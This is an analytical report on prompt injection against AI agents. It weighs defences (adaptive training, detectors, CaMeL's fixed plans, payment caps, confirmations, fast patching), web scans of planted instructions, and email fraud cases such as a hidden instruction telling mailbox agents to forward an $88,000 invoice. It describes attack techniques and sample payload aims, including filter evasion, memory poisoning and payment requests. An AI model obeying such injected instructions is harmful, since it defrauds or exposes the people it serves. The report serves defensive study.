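A defence can make attacks on agents unprofitable without making them impossible. Training and detection lower the chance that an agent obeys a payload. Permission limits, confirmations and restricted routes out lower what the attacker gains when it does. Monitoring and central fixes shorten the time for which a payload keeps working. For the first of these effects, the arithmetic is simple:

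cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If a defence makes each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, on average, for each success. Each success then costs ten times as much, which may still be very little if an attempt costs almost nothing.

### Training and detection

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in untrusted material, as Meta-SecAlign's developers did. The model did far worse against contest attacks than against AgentDojo's fixed ones. Its developers reported single-digit attack success rates on fixed tests, but the strongest adaptive attacks succeed against it more than 95% of the time. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to two features of the model's training.

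One is that the model practised only on simple attacks built from a template. The other is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, which developers use to keep a model useful. The original model obeyed injections, so the penalty pulled the new one back towards obeying them. SecPO measures the drift against a better standard:

ideal response to a message with an attack = original model's response to the same message without it

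The developers can compute the right-hand side because they add the attacks themselves during training. Chen and colleagues also trained their model on much stronger attacks that an automated search had refined over many tries. An attacker allowed 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task succeeded against the resulting model on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The new model did about as well as the original on nine tests of ordinary usefulness.

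The test favoured the attacker, who knew the user's request and the surrounding material, which a criminal writing to strangers would not know. But Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until researchers developed better attacks, and the same could happen to SecPO.

Detectors screen the incoming text and leave the model unchanged. *PromptArmor* (2025) has a second language model look for injected instructions and remove them before the agent reads the message. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, no AgentDojo attacks succeeded, while 55% did without any defence. OpenAI writes that such filters usually miss fully developed attacks. If a payload reads like a normal business request, the filter has to recognise a lie, often without the context it would need. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call defences based on recognising attacks fragile. They cite Nasr and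 colleagues (2025), who found that defences that looked strong on fixed tests mostly failed against adaptive attacks.

Detection also costs the defender money. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) measured both sides' costs for a system that repairs software automatically from bug reports. Generating a malicious report cost about $0.0003. The best detector caught 47% of malicious reports and cost about $0.0027 per report, nine times as much, which the defender has to pay for honest reports too. Detection raised the attacker's cost for each report that got through from about $0.0003 to $0.0006, which would not deter anyone.

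### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

Another approach is to design the agent so that fooling the model does little damage. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL builds on a design he proposed two years earlier.

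Willison's design uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as an address, the privileged model can refer to it by a label without receiving its contents.

Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap in this defence. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though its plan is unchanged.

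CaMeL closes the gap by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. If the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting, it works like this:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program, which fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder there.
2. A conventional piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
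3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter gives the address the same tag, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the tag against a security policy. It sends the reminder if the address is one the user already trusts, and otherwise asks the user.

Under CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole program before the system reads any email. In the earlier example of a small firm, the owner asked an assistant to summarise unread mail, and an attacker had planted a line in it telling the assistant to forward invoices. CaMeL's program would fetch the mail, summarise it and display the summary. It would have no step that sends anything, so the planted line could not cause the invoices to be forwarded.

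*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses agents with fixed plans and concludes that injected text can't make the agent take a step outside its plan. The text can still corrupt the answers that later steps rely on, which is enough for some frauds. If the owner asks the agent to pay an invoice, the plan already includes a payment, and the agent takes the account number from the invoice. Only a policy on which accounts the agent may pay would stop the money from going to a criminal. An agent with a fixed plan would also write a false summary of a forged email thread.

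The same analysis shows that tags can miss a leak when a plan includes a choice between two actions. Suppose the agent sends one of two standard replies depending on something in a private file. Neither reply quotes the file, but the recipient learns a yes-or-no fact about it. An attacker who wants whole documents would get little from this.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to specialists. Across 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The remaining attacks all succeeded because one agent included outside text in its instructions to another, which then treated that text as trusted. No attack succeeded against a revised version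 that passes outside text between agents separately from the instructions.

Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 24.6% to 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have beaten it. Unlike a well-trained model's defences, CaMeL's protection against new actions doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so rewording a payload doesn't help the attacker.

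On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the agent's completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers also had to document in advance what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports less favourable results for CaMeL. In its tests, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had adapted CaMeL to their own setup, which may have caused it to fail some tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

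Fixed plans are harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because the planner has to allow for pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks that it can't see. Foerster and colleagues built a version of CaMeL for these agents. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. It kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally. A deceptive element on a web page could steer the agent into a branch that suited the attacker, such as clicking a malicious advertisement.

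Some jobs, such as dealing with whatever arrives in an inbox, don't fit a fixed plan because the agent has to read the outside material to find out what to do. CaMeL could handle a narrower standing instruction, such as paying invoices from approved suppliers into accounts already on file. The unattended agents that would save their owners the most work are therefore among the hardest to protect with a fixed plan.

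### Limiting what an obedient agent can do

Simpler restrictions also work after a payload has fooled the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. In one design, a customer-service agent can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, and never reads the results. In another, a separate model examines each file and can output only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but couldn't use it to make the agent send them other files.

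David C passes on a rule of thumb that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the stranger does.

OpenAI reached a similar position by treating prompt injection as social engineering of the model. It wrote in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble attempts to deceive people, so it assumes that some will succeed. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes deceive the worker, so the employer's systems cap refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends putting an agent under the same controls as a person in its position.

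A cap on payments directly reduces the value of a successful attack. In the earlier invented example, one mailbox in 200,000 led to a payment of $1,000 through an agent, so a criminal could afford to spend up to half a cent per mailbox. If the agent could pay no more than $100 without further checks, the criminal could afford only a twentieth of a cent.

To prevent data theft, OpenAI uses a system called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI writes that most of the attacks it knows of fail before this point because the model refuses. It gives no success rate for either the refusals or Safe Url, and the attacks it knows of may not include the most successful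 ones.

### Approval fatigue

Confirmations are useful because an attacker has to fool a person as well as an agent. If owners reject four out of five fraudulent payments that their agents propose, each stolen payment costs the criminal five times as much. But these criminals are already good at deceiving people.

The owner may also see less evidence of fraud than the victim of an ordinary false invoice, who can open the email and notice an odd sender or strange phrasing. An owner who approves a payment in an app may see only the supplier's name, an amount and the agent's explanation, all of which may come from the criminal's message. A confirmation is more useful if it shows something the attacker can't control, such as a warning that the account number differs from the one on file.

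Frequent approval requests make careless approval more likely. An owner who approves 40 actions every working day will see about 10,000 a year. If one is fraudulent, approving them all unread gives the right result 9,999 times. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, though they base this on general experience and did not measure it. Willison raises the same worry about CaMeL, which prompts the user whenever its policies don't settle a question. He points out that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing attack in 2025 while jet-lagged.

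OpenAI advises users to check confirmation requests carefully, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Such advice may not achieve much, since phishing training did little to help the hospital employees in the San Diego experiment. Having the agent ask less often is more promising. If it pays known suppliers automatically and asks only about new account numbers, the owner has a few unusual requests to consider each month. Too many requests may also lead users to switch approvals off, which removes the protection.

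### Shortening a payload's life

A vendor can stop an attack from working for long, even though it can't prevent every attack in advance. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers it pays for reports, and public disclosures. Its staff reproduce each attack and generate variants, then use the variants to retrain detectors and make Gemini itself more resistant.

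Retraining takes time, so Google also has a central set of rules that it can change quickly. These cover which actions need confirmation, which links an answer may contain and which tools an agent may use one after another. Google tests a new defence by running simulated attacks on its products with and without it. Gavish reports that training the model has made attacks succeed less often, but doesn't give success rates or say how long a typical fix takes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much harder Google has made attacks.

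OpenAI has a similar process for its Atlas browser agent. An automated attacker searches for new kinds of injection, and OpenAI responds to each successful kind with further training and changes to the surrounding safeguards, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*.

Operators can also look for attacks in progress. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries to get a payload right, and failed tool calls can reveal those tries before one succeeds. This works best when the attacker practises on the target's own system, because the target can't see attempts made on a private account elsewhere.

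*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a defender chooses its investments first and an attacker then reacts. At the lowest attack cost tested, the defender does best by putting all its extra spending into faster repair. Compared with a defender who can't speed up repairs, this cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's own units. Faster repair also gives the attacker less reason to invest in attacks. The model covers AI security in general, and its numbers don't come from real incidents.

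A quick fix protects more agents when they read the payload gradually. If a thousand assistants would read it over ten days, as their owners ask for summaries, a fix after one day protects about 900 of them. The same fix would protect none of a thousand unattended agents that read the payload within an hour of a mass mailing.

### Whether a defence has to be perfect

Willison (2025) rejects an argument he often hears, that a 99% effective defence is worthwhile because no security measure is perfect. Parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely when programmers apply them correctly, and he thinks it is reasonable to want the same for prompt injection. He argues that if defences against SQL injection were only 99% effective, no online activity that relies on SQL databases would be safe.

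The economic reply is that a defence only has to make the attack a bad investment. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* gives the condition in a general model of cyberattacks. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack stops paying when

chance of blocking it > 1 − (cost of an attempt ÷ gain from a success)

If an attempt costs $0.0003, as the malicious bug reports did, and a success brings in $1,000, the defence would have to block 99.99997% of attempts to remove the attacker's profit. This figure supports Willison's position less than it seems to, because the formula assumes that every unblocked attempt succeeds, and most emails reach mailboxes with no agent that can make payments.

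A fairer test uses the average gain per mailbox before the new defence is added. In the invented example that was half a cent, so blocking 94% of the remaining successes would be enough to remove the profit, and a 99% defence would make the attack lose money. Suppose instead that capable agents read half of all mailboxes rather than 5%, and that 10% of the agents that obey complete the payment rather than 1%. The average gain rises to 50 cents per mailbox, and the defence has to block 99.94% to remove the profit. At 99%, the criminal would still gain half a cent per mailbox on an outlay of 0.03 cents. Sending the mail would add to that outlay. Even so, an imperfect defence that is good enough while few agents can make payments may become inadequate as more of them can.

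A combined attack is easier to deter, because the added instruction puts the attacker's existing income at risk. A 99% defence would cut compliance in the example from 1% to 0.01%. That is well below the break-even rate, even if every mailbox has a capable agent. This again assumes that only 1% of obedient agents complete the payment. If 10% did, adding the instruction would be profitable once agents read about 75% of mailboxes.

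These calculations all assume that each mailbox has a separate 99% chance of stopping an attack. But when a test finds a defence 99% effective, it usually means the defence stopped 99 out of 100 different payloads. A criminal who can test payloads against the defence will look for one that gets through and send it to everyone. The defence may then stop almost none of those attacks until the vendor notices the payload and blocks it. The economic reply therefore holds only if finding such a payload is expensive or the vendor blocks it quickly. It is weakest for a targeted attack on a company whose agent can move large sums of money, because one success could pay for a lot of testing.

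### The official positions

In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because detectors, special training and labels all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He warns readers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI wrote that month that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

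CaMeL is consistent with this. It limits what a confused model can do, as David C recommends, but doesn't make the model any harder to confuse.

On 30 April 2026, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, announced joint guidance with its Five Eyes partners in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It says agents should have the fewest privileges their task requires, and a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

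One of its scenarios resembles a fraud that a criminal would want to commit. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action, so the company is slow to notice.

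An organisation that followed the guidance fully would have few agents worth attacking. The agencies ask organisations to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency, at least until security practices and standards mature. But they wrote the guidance mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry. The owner of a small firm who buys an agent to save an hour of paperwork a day puts efficiency first, and is less likely to have read the guidance or to have anyone to monitor the agent.

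## Scans of the public web: who plants instructions and why

Scans of the public web give the best available count of attempts, because researchers can't search strangers' mailboxes for planted instructions. The scans can't show whether an agent obeyed or whether anyone lost money. Most of the people who planted the instructions they find don't seem to be criminals.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases that suggest a prompt injection, and checked the matches by hand. The addresses came from half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers also looked for examples using Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet. In all, they confirmed 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages.

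### Rare text that many sites copy

Common Crawl alone supplied 9,676 of those pages, or about eight per million addresses. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across one roughly every three and a half years. Real agents don't choose pages at random, though, and the rate was lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and higher for some topics, such as job listings and shopping.

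Fewer people are planting instructions than the page count suggests. The Common Crawl pages came from 285 hosts (roughly, websites), an average of 34 pages each. Censys and Shodan added about 2,000 pages from another 1,750 or so hosts. The researchers used those two sources to look for examples, so the extra hosts show more of what people plant but not how common planting is.

Much of the wording is copied too. Khodayari and colleagues grouped instances with nearly the same wording into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of all instances. The most common template appeared 3,504 times.

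The instruction was in the site's own content in 78.4% of instances, in material on third-party platforms in 20.1%, and in user contributions, such as comments, in only 1.4%. A fraudster who wanted to reach agents through a popular site would probably have to use its comments or forums, and the scan found few instructions there.

The instructions also tend to stay up. The researchers looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of the copies from a year earlier already contained an injection.

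### Mostly aimed at scrapers

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instances by what each instruction was meant to achieve:

| Motive | Instances | Hosts | Typical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Make the model produce nonsense or endless text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Stop the reuse of personal details or copyrighted work |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Make an automated visitor reveal itself |
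| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Override the model's task for no evident purpose |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 139 | Win recommendations, citations or good reviews |
| Exfiltration | 13 | 10 | Obtain hidden prompts or secrets |

The categories overlap, so the rows add up to 20,249 rather than 15,387. One instruction might forbid copying and also tell the model to output rubbish.

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruptive instructions as offensive, which makes the web sound more hostile than it probably is. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had instructions to protect data, so at least 1,617 had both. Many of the disruptive instructions are therefore probably site owners' attempts to spoil the material for scrapers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. Fewer owners may have thought of this independently than the overlap suggests. More than 1,000 hosts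 used the same non-standard technical field, almost always once each, and it looks like a setting that people copied from one another.

Some site owners plant instructions in job application forms, forums or sign-up pages to identify bots. An AI agent that follows the instruction includes a telltale phrase in its answer, and the owner can then reject the application or block the account. Few people would call this kind of prompt injection a crime.

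Reputation manipulation is the largest category with a clear commercial purpose. It includes 1,040 attempts to promote content or products, 542 to force citations and 502 to force positive reviews. All the attempts to force citations came from two hosts, so some of these numbers reflect very few people. Another 48 instances promoted job candidates to automated recruiters.

The scan found only 13 attempts to steal data. Nine targeted the developer's standing instructions, and four targeted secrets such as access keys. The scan also found 157 instructions that imitated computer commands, including commands to delete files or databases, but deleting a stranger's files earns the author no money.

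### What happens when a model reads them

To test whether these instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response, and a snapshot of the page's structure after a browser had loaded it. The researchers read all 5,200 answers.

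The models followed the planted instructions in 81 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for the full response. On plain text, small models followed the instructions 8% of the time, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed them in five of their 800 trials across all formats.

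Khodayari and colleagues suggest that HTML helps because it contains signs that the page's author has hidden the text from human visitors, as in about 87% of the instances in the collection. Plain text lacks those signs. The structure itself does seem to protect the model, though the low HTML rate could also reflect pages that were too long for some models, which failed to produce a usable summary in 20.3% of trials. Snapshots had the same low rate as HTML but seldom caused failures, and leaving out the failed trials would raise the HTML rate only to about 1.4%.

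The plain-text rate could be too low for a different reason. About half of all the instances in the collection were in headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. Reducing a page to text discards its headers, so some of the 100 instructions may never have reached the model in that format.

In six trials, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German. The injections could have done little more harm than that, because the models had no tools and their only task was to write a summary. An agent that follows an injected instruction to switch languages won't necessarily follow one to send money.

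Most of the people who planted these instructions also had not refined their text against a particular model, as the contestants in the earlier experiments did. The trials are a reasonable guide to how casual web injections affect a summary, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a payload that a criminal has tested and aimed at an agent with access to money.

### Google's 32% increase

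For its April 2026 report, Google also searched Common Crawl, which publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. A simple search for suspicious phrases mostly turns up articles that explain prompt injection, so Google filtered the results in three stages. Software first matched common phrases. Gemini then judged the purpose of each match and whether it fit the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed what was left.

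Most of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, attempts to promote a business, or guidance to help AI summaries include the right context. One site tried to lure agents to a page that would send them endless text. Some promotional instructions were more elaborate, and one appeared to come from an automated marketing tool.

Google counted only data theft and destruction as malicious. It found a few attempts at theft, which were cruder than the promotional ones. The example it published was a site owner's experiment. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as the exfiltration methods that researchers published in 2025. The attempts at destruction also seemed to come mainly from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

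News reports picked up Google's figure of a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute count, so the increase is hard to interpret. If the count rose from 25 to 33, chance could easily explain it. A rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be far too large for chance, but a single operator could cause it by adding the same text to 800 pages. Snapshots also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for that.

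If the increase is real and continues at the same pace, the number of malicious cases will triple in a year. At that rate, the 13 exfiltration attempts in the other scan would grow to about 40, still a tiny number for a billion pages. The malicious category also includes pranks, so some of the growth could come from more people making the same joke about deleting files. Google reads the trend as growing interest in these attacks, which is plausible, but the figure doesn't show that the interest comes from thieves.

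### Collections by security companies

Security companies have published smaller collections that include more serious attempts. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, Unit 42, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes 12 cases and 22 techniques for delivering or disguising a payload.

Its main case is a scam page that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. It also contained 24 injection attempts aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements, apparently to get the scam approved. Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of an AI advertising review, but its evidence shows only an attempt, and it says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed system.

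In another case, a phishing site posed as a well-known betting platform and tried to get AI models to recommend it as the official one. Fraudsters made both pages, and their intended victims are still people. In the first case they want to get past an AI system, and in the second they want it to refer victims to them. Fraudsters can use prompt injection this way without finding an agent that can make payments, and they can collect the money as they did before.

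A few other pages were designed to get money from the agent itself. Unit 42 lists attempts to make an agent buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, make a donation and send $5,000 through PayPal. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani, describes payloads that the company found on live sites. Two of the ten were meant to trigger payments, and one of those was the same $5,000 transfer, found on a site that Unit 42 also lists. The others included self-promotion, attempts to stop a model from summarising a page, and pranks. One was a request for a secret key, but it also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may have been part of a game.

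Sewani takes the exact amount and instructions in the $5,000 request as a sign that its author meant it to be used. The author would have received the money if an agent had obeyed. But someone could also have written the request in a minute as a joke. Neither company reports that any agent made a payment.

Sewani also argues that the shared wording on several sites points to organised tools rather than isolated experiments. The larger scan suggests instead that website owners are copying from each other, as they often do, since most of the injections it found used a few dozen templates and most were on people's own sites. According to Help Net Security, neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

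These collections prove that such pages exist, but can't show how common they are. Unit 42 reports that 14.2% of the intentions it identified were to destroy data, but doesn't give the total number of cases. In the scan by Khodayari and colleagues, only about 1% of instances imitated computer commands. The two sets of categories don't match exactly, but such a large gap probably also reflects where each team looked and what it chose to record. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the alarming cases.

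### Why promotion pays before theft

Ordinary businesses use prompt injection more routinely than thieves do. In February, Microsoft (2026) described how companies were adding hidden requests to "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. When a reader clicks the button, an AI assistant opens with a prefilled message. Along with the request for a summary, the message includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, so that the assistant will favour it in later conversations.

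Microsoft reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can use just by installing a plugin. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

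Unlike text planted on a page, the company's request reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so a model that ignored every instruction in outside material might still follow it. Microsoft didn't measure how often the requests worked. It reports that results varied between assistants and that some behaviours it had seen earlier in Copilot no longer occurred.

Promotion is attractive partly because, unlike theft, it needs no money mules or stolen accounts. If an assistant recommends a shop, the customer pays at the shop's normal checkout. In an example with invented figures, assistants read a shop's page 10,000 times a month and follow a planted instruction to recommend the shop in 1% of those reads. If 2% of the 100 people who get the recommendation buy something, at a profit of $20 each, the shop earns an extra $40 a month.

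Suppose a thief plants a payment instruction on an equally popular page. As in the earlier invoice example, 5% of the agents can make payments, 1% of those obey the instruction, and 1% of those that obey complete a $1,000 payment. The thief would average $50 a month, slightly more than the shop. But that amounts to one payment every 20 months, which the thief still has to cash out. The shop gets two extra sales a month and doesn't have to launder the money.

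The risks differ as well. Google's search rules treat attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and a site that breaks them may drop in the rankings or disappear from the results. PPC Land dates the wording about AI to 15 May 2026 and says it clarified existing rules without adding new ones. Microsoft's Bing has its own ban, and Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* reports that offending sites could face demotion or removal. Removal would hurt a shop that depends on search traffic, but it is much less serious than a fraud charge.

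Cheating is also easy to mistake for marketing. Bing expanded its ban into a full section in early 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. In the same rewrite, Bing recognised "generative engine optimization", the practice of making a site more likely to appear in AI answers, as a subject for official advice. A marketing agency already paid to do that work may see a hidden request as one more technique.

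Site owners who want to keep scrapers away need even less success, because an instruction takes almost no effort to add. Some will think it worthwhile if it spoils 1% of the summaries made from their work, and others may only want to register a protest. The instruction probably won't protect much, because a scraper that just stores pages for later use doesn't run a model on them at the time.

Thieves could still benefit from marketers' work. Marketers have a reason to learn which wording works on which assistant and to sell that knowledge as a product, and a scam shop can install the same plugin as an honest one. The easiest next step for fraudsters may therefore be to get agents to recommend scams to users, as the false betting site tried to do.

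### Where the scans can't look

A web scan can't find instructions in email, where an invoice fraudster would put them. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind logins and most social media, where anyone can put text in front of other people's agents. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that people outside research already use such content to manipulate AI search. Google has left social media for a separate study.

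Both scans also depended on known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their instances tried to replace the model's task outright, and conclude that direct commands are far more common than subtle persuasion. They found this partly because their search phrases were typical of direct commands. The search would probably have missed text like the fake help guides in the earlier experiment on coding agents. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed disguised wording and languages other than English, and that they didn't examine text inside images. They describe their count as a lower bound.

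A site can also show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else, including the program that collects pages for Common Crawl. Thieves have much more reason to do this than honest owners who want to deter scrapers. The scans therefore probably miss a larger share of the thieves than of the marketers and pranksters, though nobody knows how much larger.

The two scans give some evidence against widespread crude theft. If thieves had put plainly worded payment requests on many ordinary pages, both scans should have found many of them. But the newest snapshot that either team reports scanning is from February 2026, and agents have become more capable since then.

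## Case reports: email fraud and payment theft aimed at agents

Companies that filter email for other businesses can search mailboxes, which web scans can't reach. They see a message arrive but usually not what the recipient's agent does with it, so they can document an attempted attack much more easily than they can show that the agent obeyed it or that it caused a loss. Like the companies that collected injections from web pages, they sell protection against the attacks they report.

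### Hidden text for the mail filter

Many of the injections that these companies have found in email were aimed at security software. On 6 September 2025, criminals sent a false Booking.com invoice containing text that human readers couldn't see. According to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, the security company StrongestLayer found that this text instructed language models to classify the email as harmless. Even if the scanner had followed this instruction, the criminals would still have had to deceive the person who opened the email.

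Researchers can't always tell what hidden text is for. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher who found a passage closely resembling a prompt in a phishing email. The researcher couldn't say "with absolute certainty" that the attacker meant it as an injection, because it might have been noise to confuse filters or a false flag.

Other hidden text contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security company Sublime, describe two scams from 2026. One posed as a cloud storage renewal notice and contained text from a real Adidas newsletter. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that enough harmless prose would make a filter classify the whole message as harmless, but Sublime's filter caught both.

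Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls this "indirect" prompt injection and reserves "direct" for emails that try to make an agent act. Most researchers use the two words differently, and by their definition a newsletter that gives the model no instruction isn't prompt injection. It is more like the invisible characters that loan spammers used against mail filters in early 2026.

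Bertiger and Wescott were sceptical of the alarm about email agents, writing that the kind of injection that makes headlines made up less than 1% of what they saw. They thought attacks on agents that manage mailboxes were mostly proofs of concept and would stay rare until such agents are common. They also suggested that developers already defend their agents against injection, which pushes attackers towards other tactics.

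In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool security tools made up "almost all" of the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. Wescott told IT Brew that he had observed "a few dozen" distinct cases of hidden text in one week, but had not seen the tactic work. If Sublime saw that many cases every week and 1% of them targeted agents, it would come across one every two or three weeks.

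These figures cover only the attacks on one company's customers that its software recognised. Still, they are a good reason not to count every report of "email prompt injection" as an attack on an agent.

### The invoices of 22 October 2026

In October, Sublime found a campaign whose hidden text did address an agent. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails sent mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. The senders posed as the chief executive or co-founder of the recipient's company and attached an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity firm. They added a fake email history to make the invoice look like part of an existing conversation. They also offered a 10% discount, worth about $8,800, that was about to expire, so a controller who took time to check risked missing it.

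So far this was ordinary business email compromise, and the sum was below the average of about $123,000 in complaints to the FBI. But the email also contained an instruction, hidden from the controller, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and the invoice, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts payable address at the same company.

Forwarding an email is a much smaller request than making a payment. The agent doesn't need access to the company's money, and forwarding invoices is a normal task for an office assistant. The message would also come from the controller's mailbox, so a clerk might assume that the controller had approved it. Because it would stay inside the company, a rule against sending data to outsiders wouldn't stop it. A person or an automated payment process would still have to pay the invoice.

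The earlier invoice example, which uses invented figures, suggests why a criminal might prefer to have agents forward an invoice to staff rather than pay it. In that example, only 1% of the agents that obeyed completed a payment, and the added instruction broke even once capable agents read 7.5% of mailboxes. If agents only have to forward the invoice, and staff pay 5% of those forwarded, the break-even share falls to 1.5%.

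Sublime tried the email on several models. Some didn't mention the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and advised the user to report it. None of these responses would have helped the criminals, and a summary that repeated the instruction might have exposed them. But Sublime tested only summaries, which doesn't show what an agent with permission to forward mail would have done. Trent doesn't report that any agent forwarded an invoice or that any company paid one, so the campaign counts as an attempt.

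Sublime Security published its own report, "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents", on 26 October, five days after announcing a way to stop prompt injection in email. Sublime benefits from a fresh example of the threat because it has a new product to sell. The timing could also be innocent, because Sublime found the campaign with its injection detector, and similar emails may have gone unnoticed before it had one. Trent doesn't say how many emails the criminals sent or how many companies received them.

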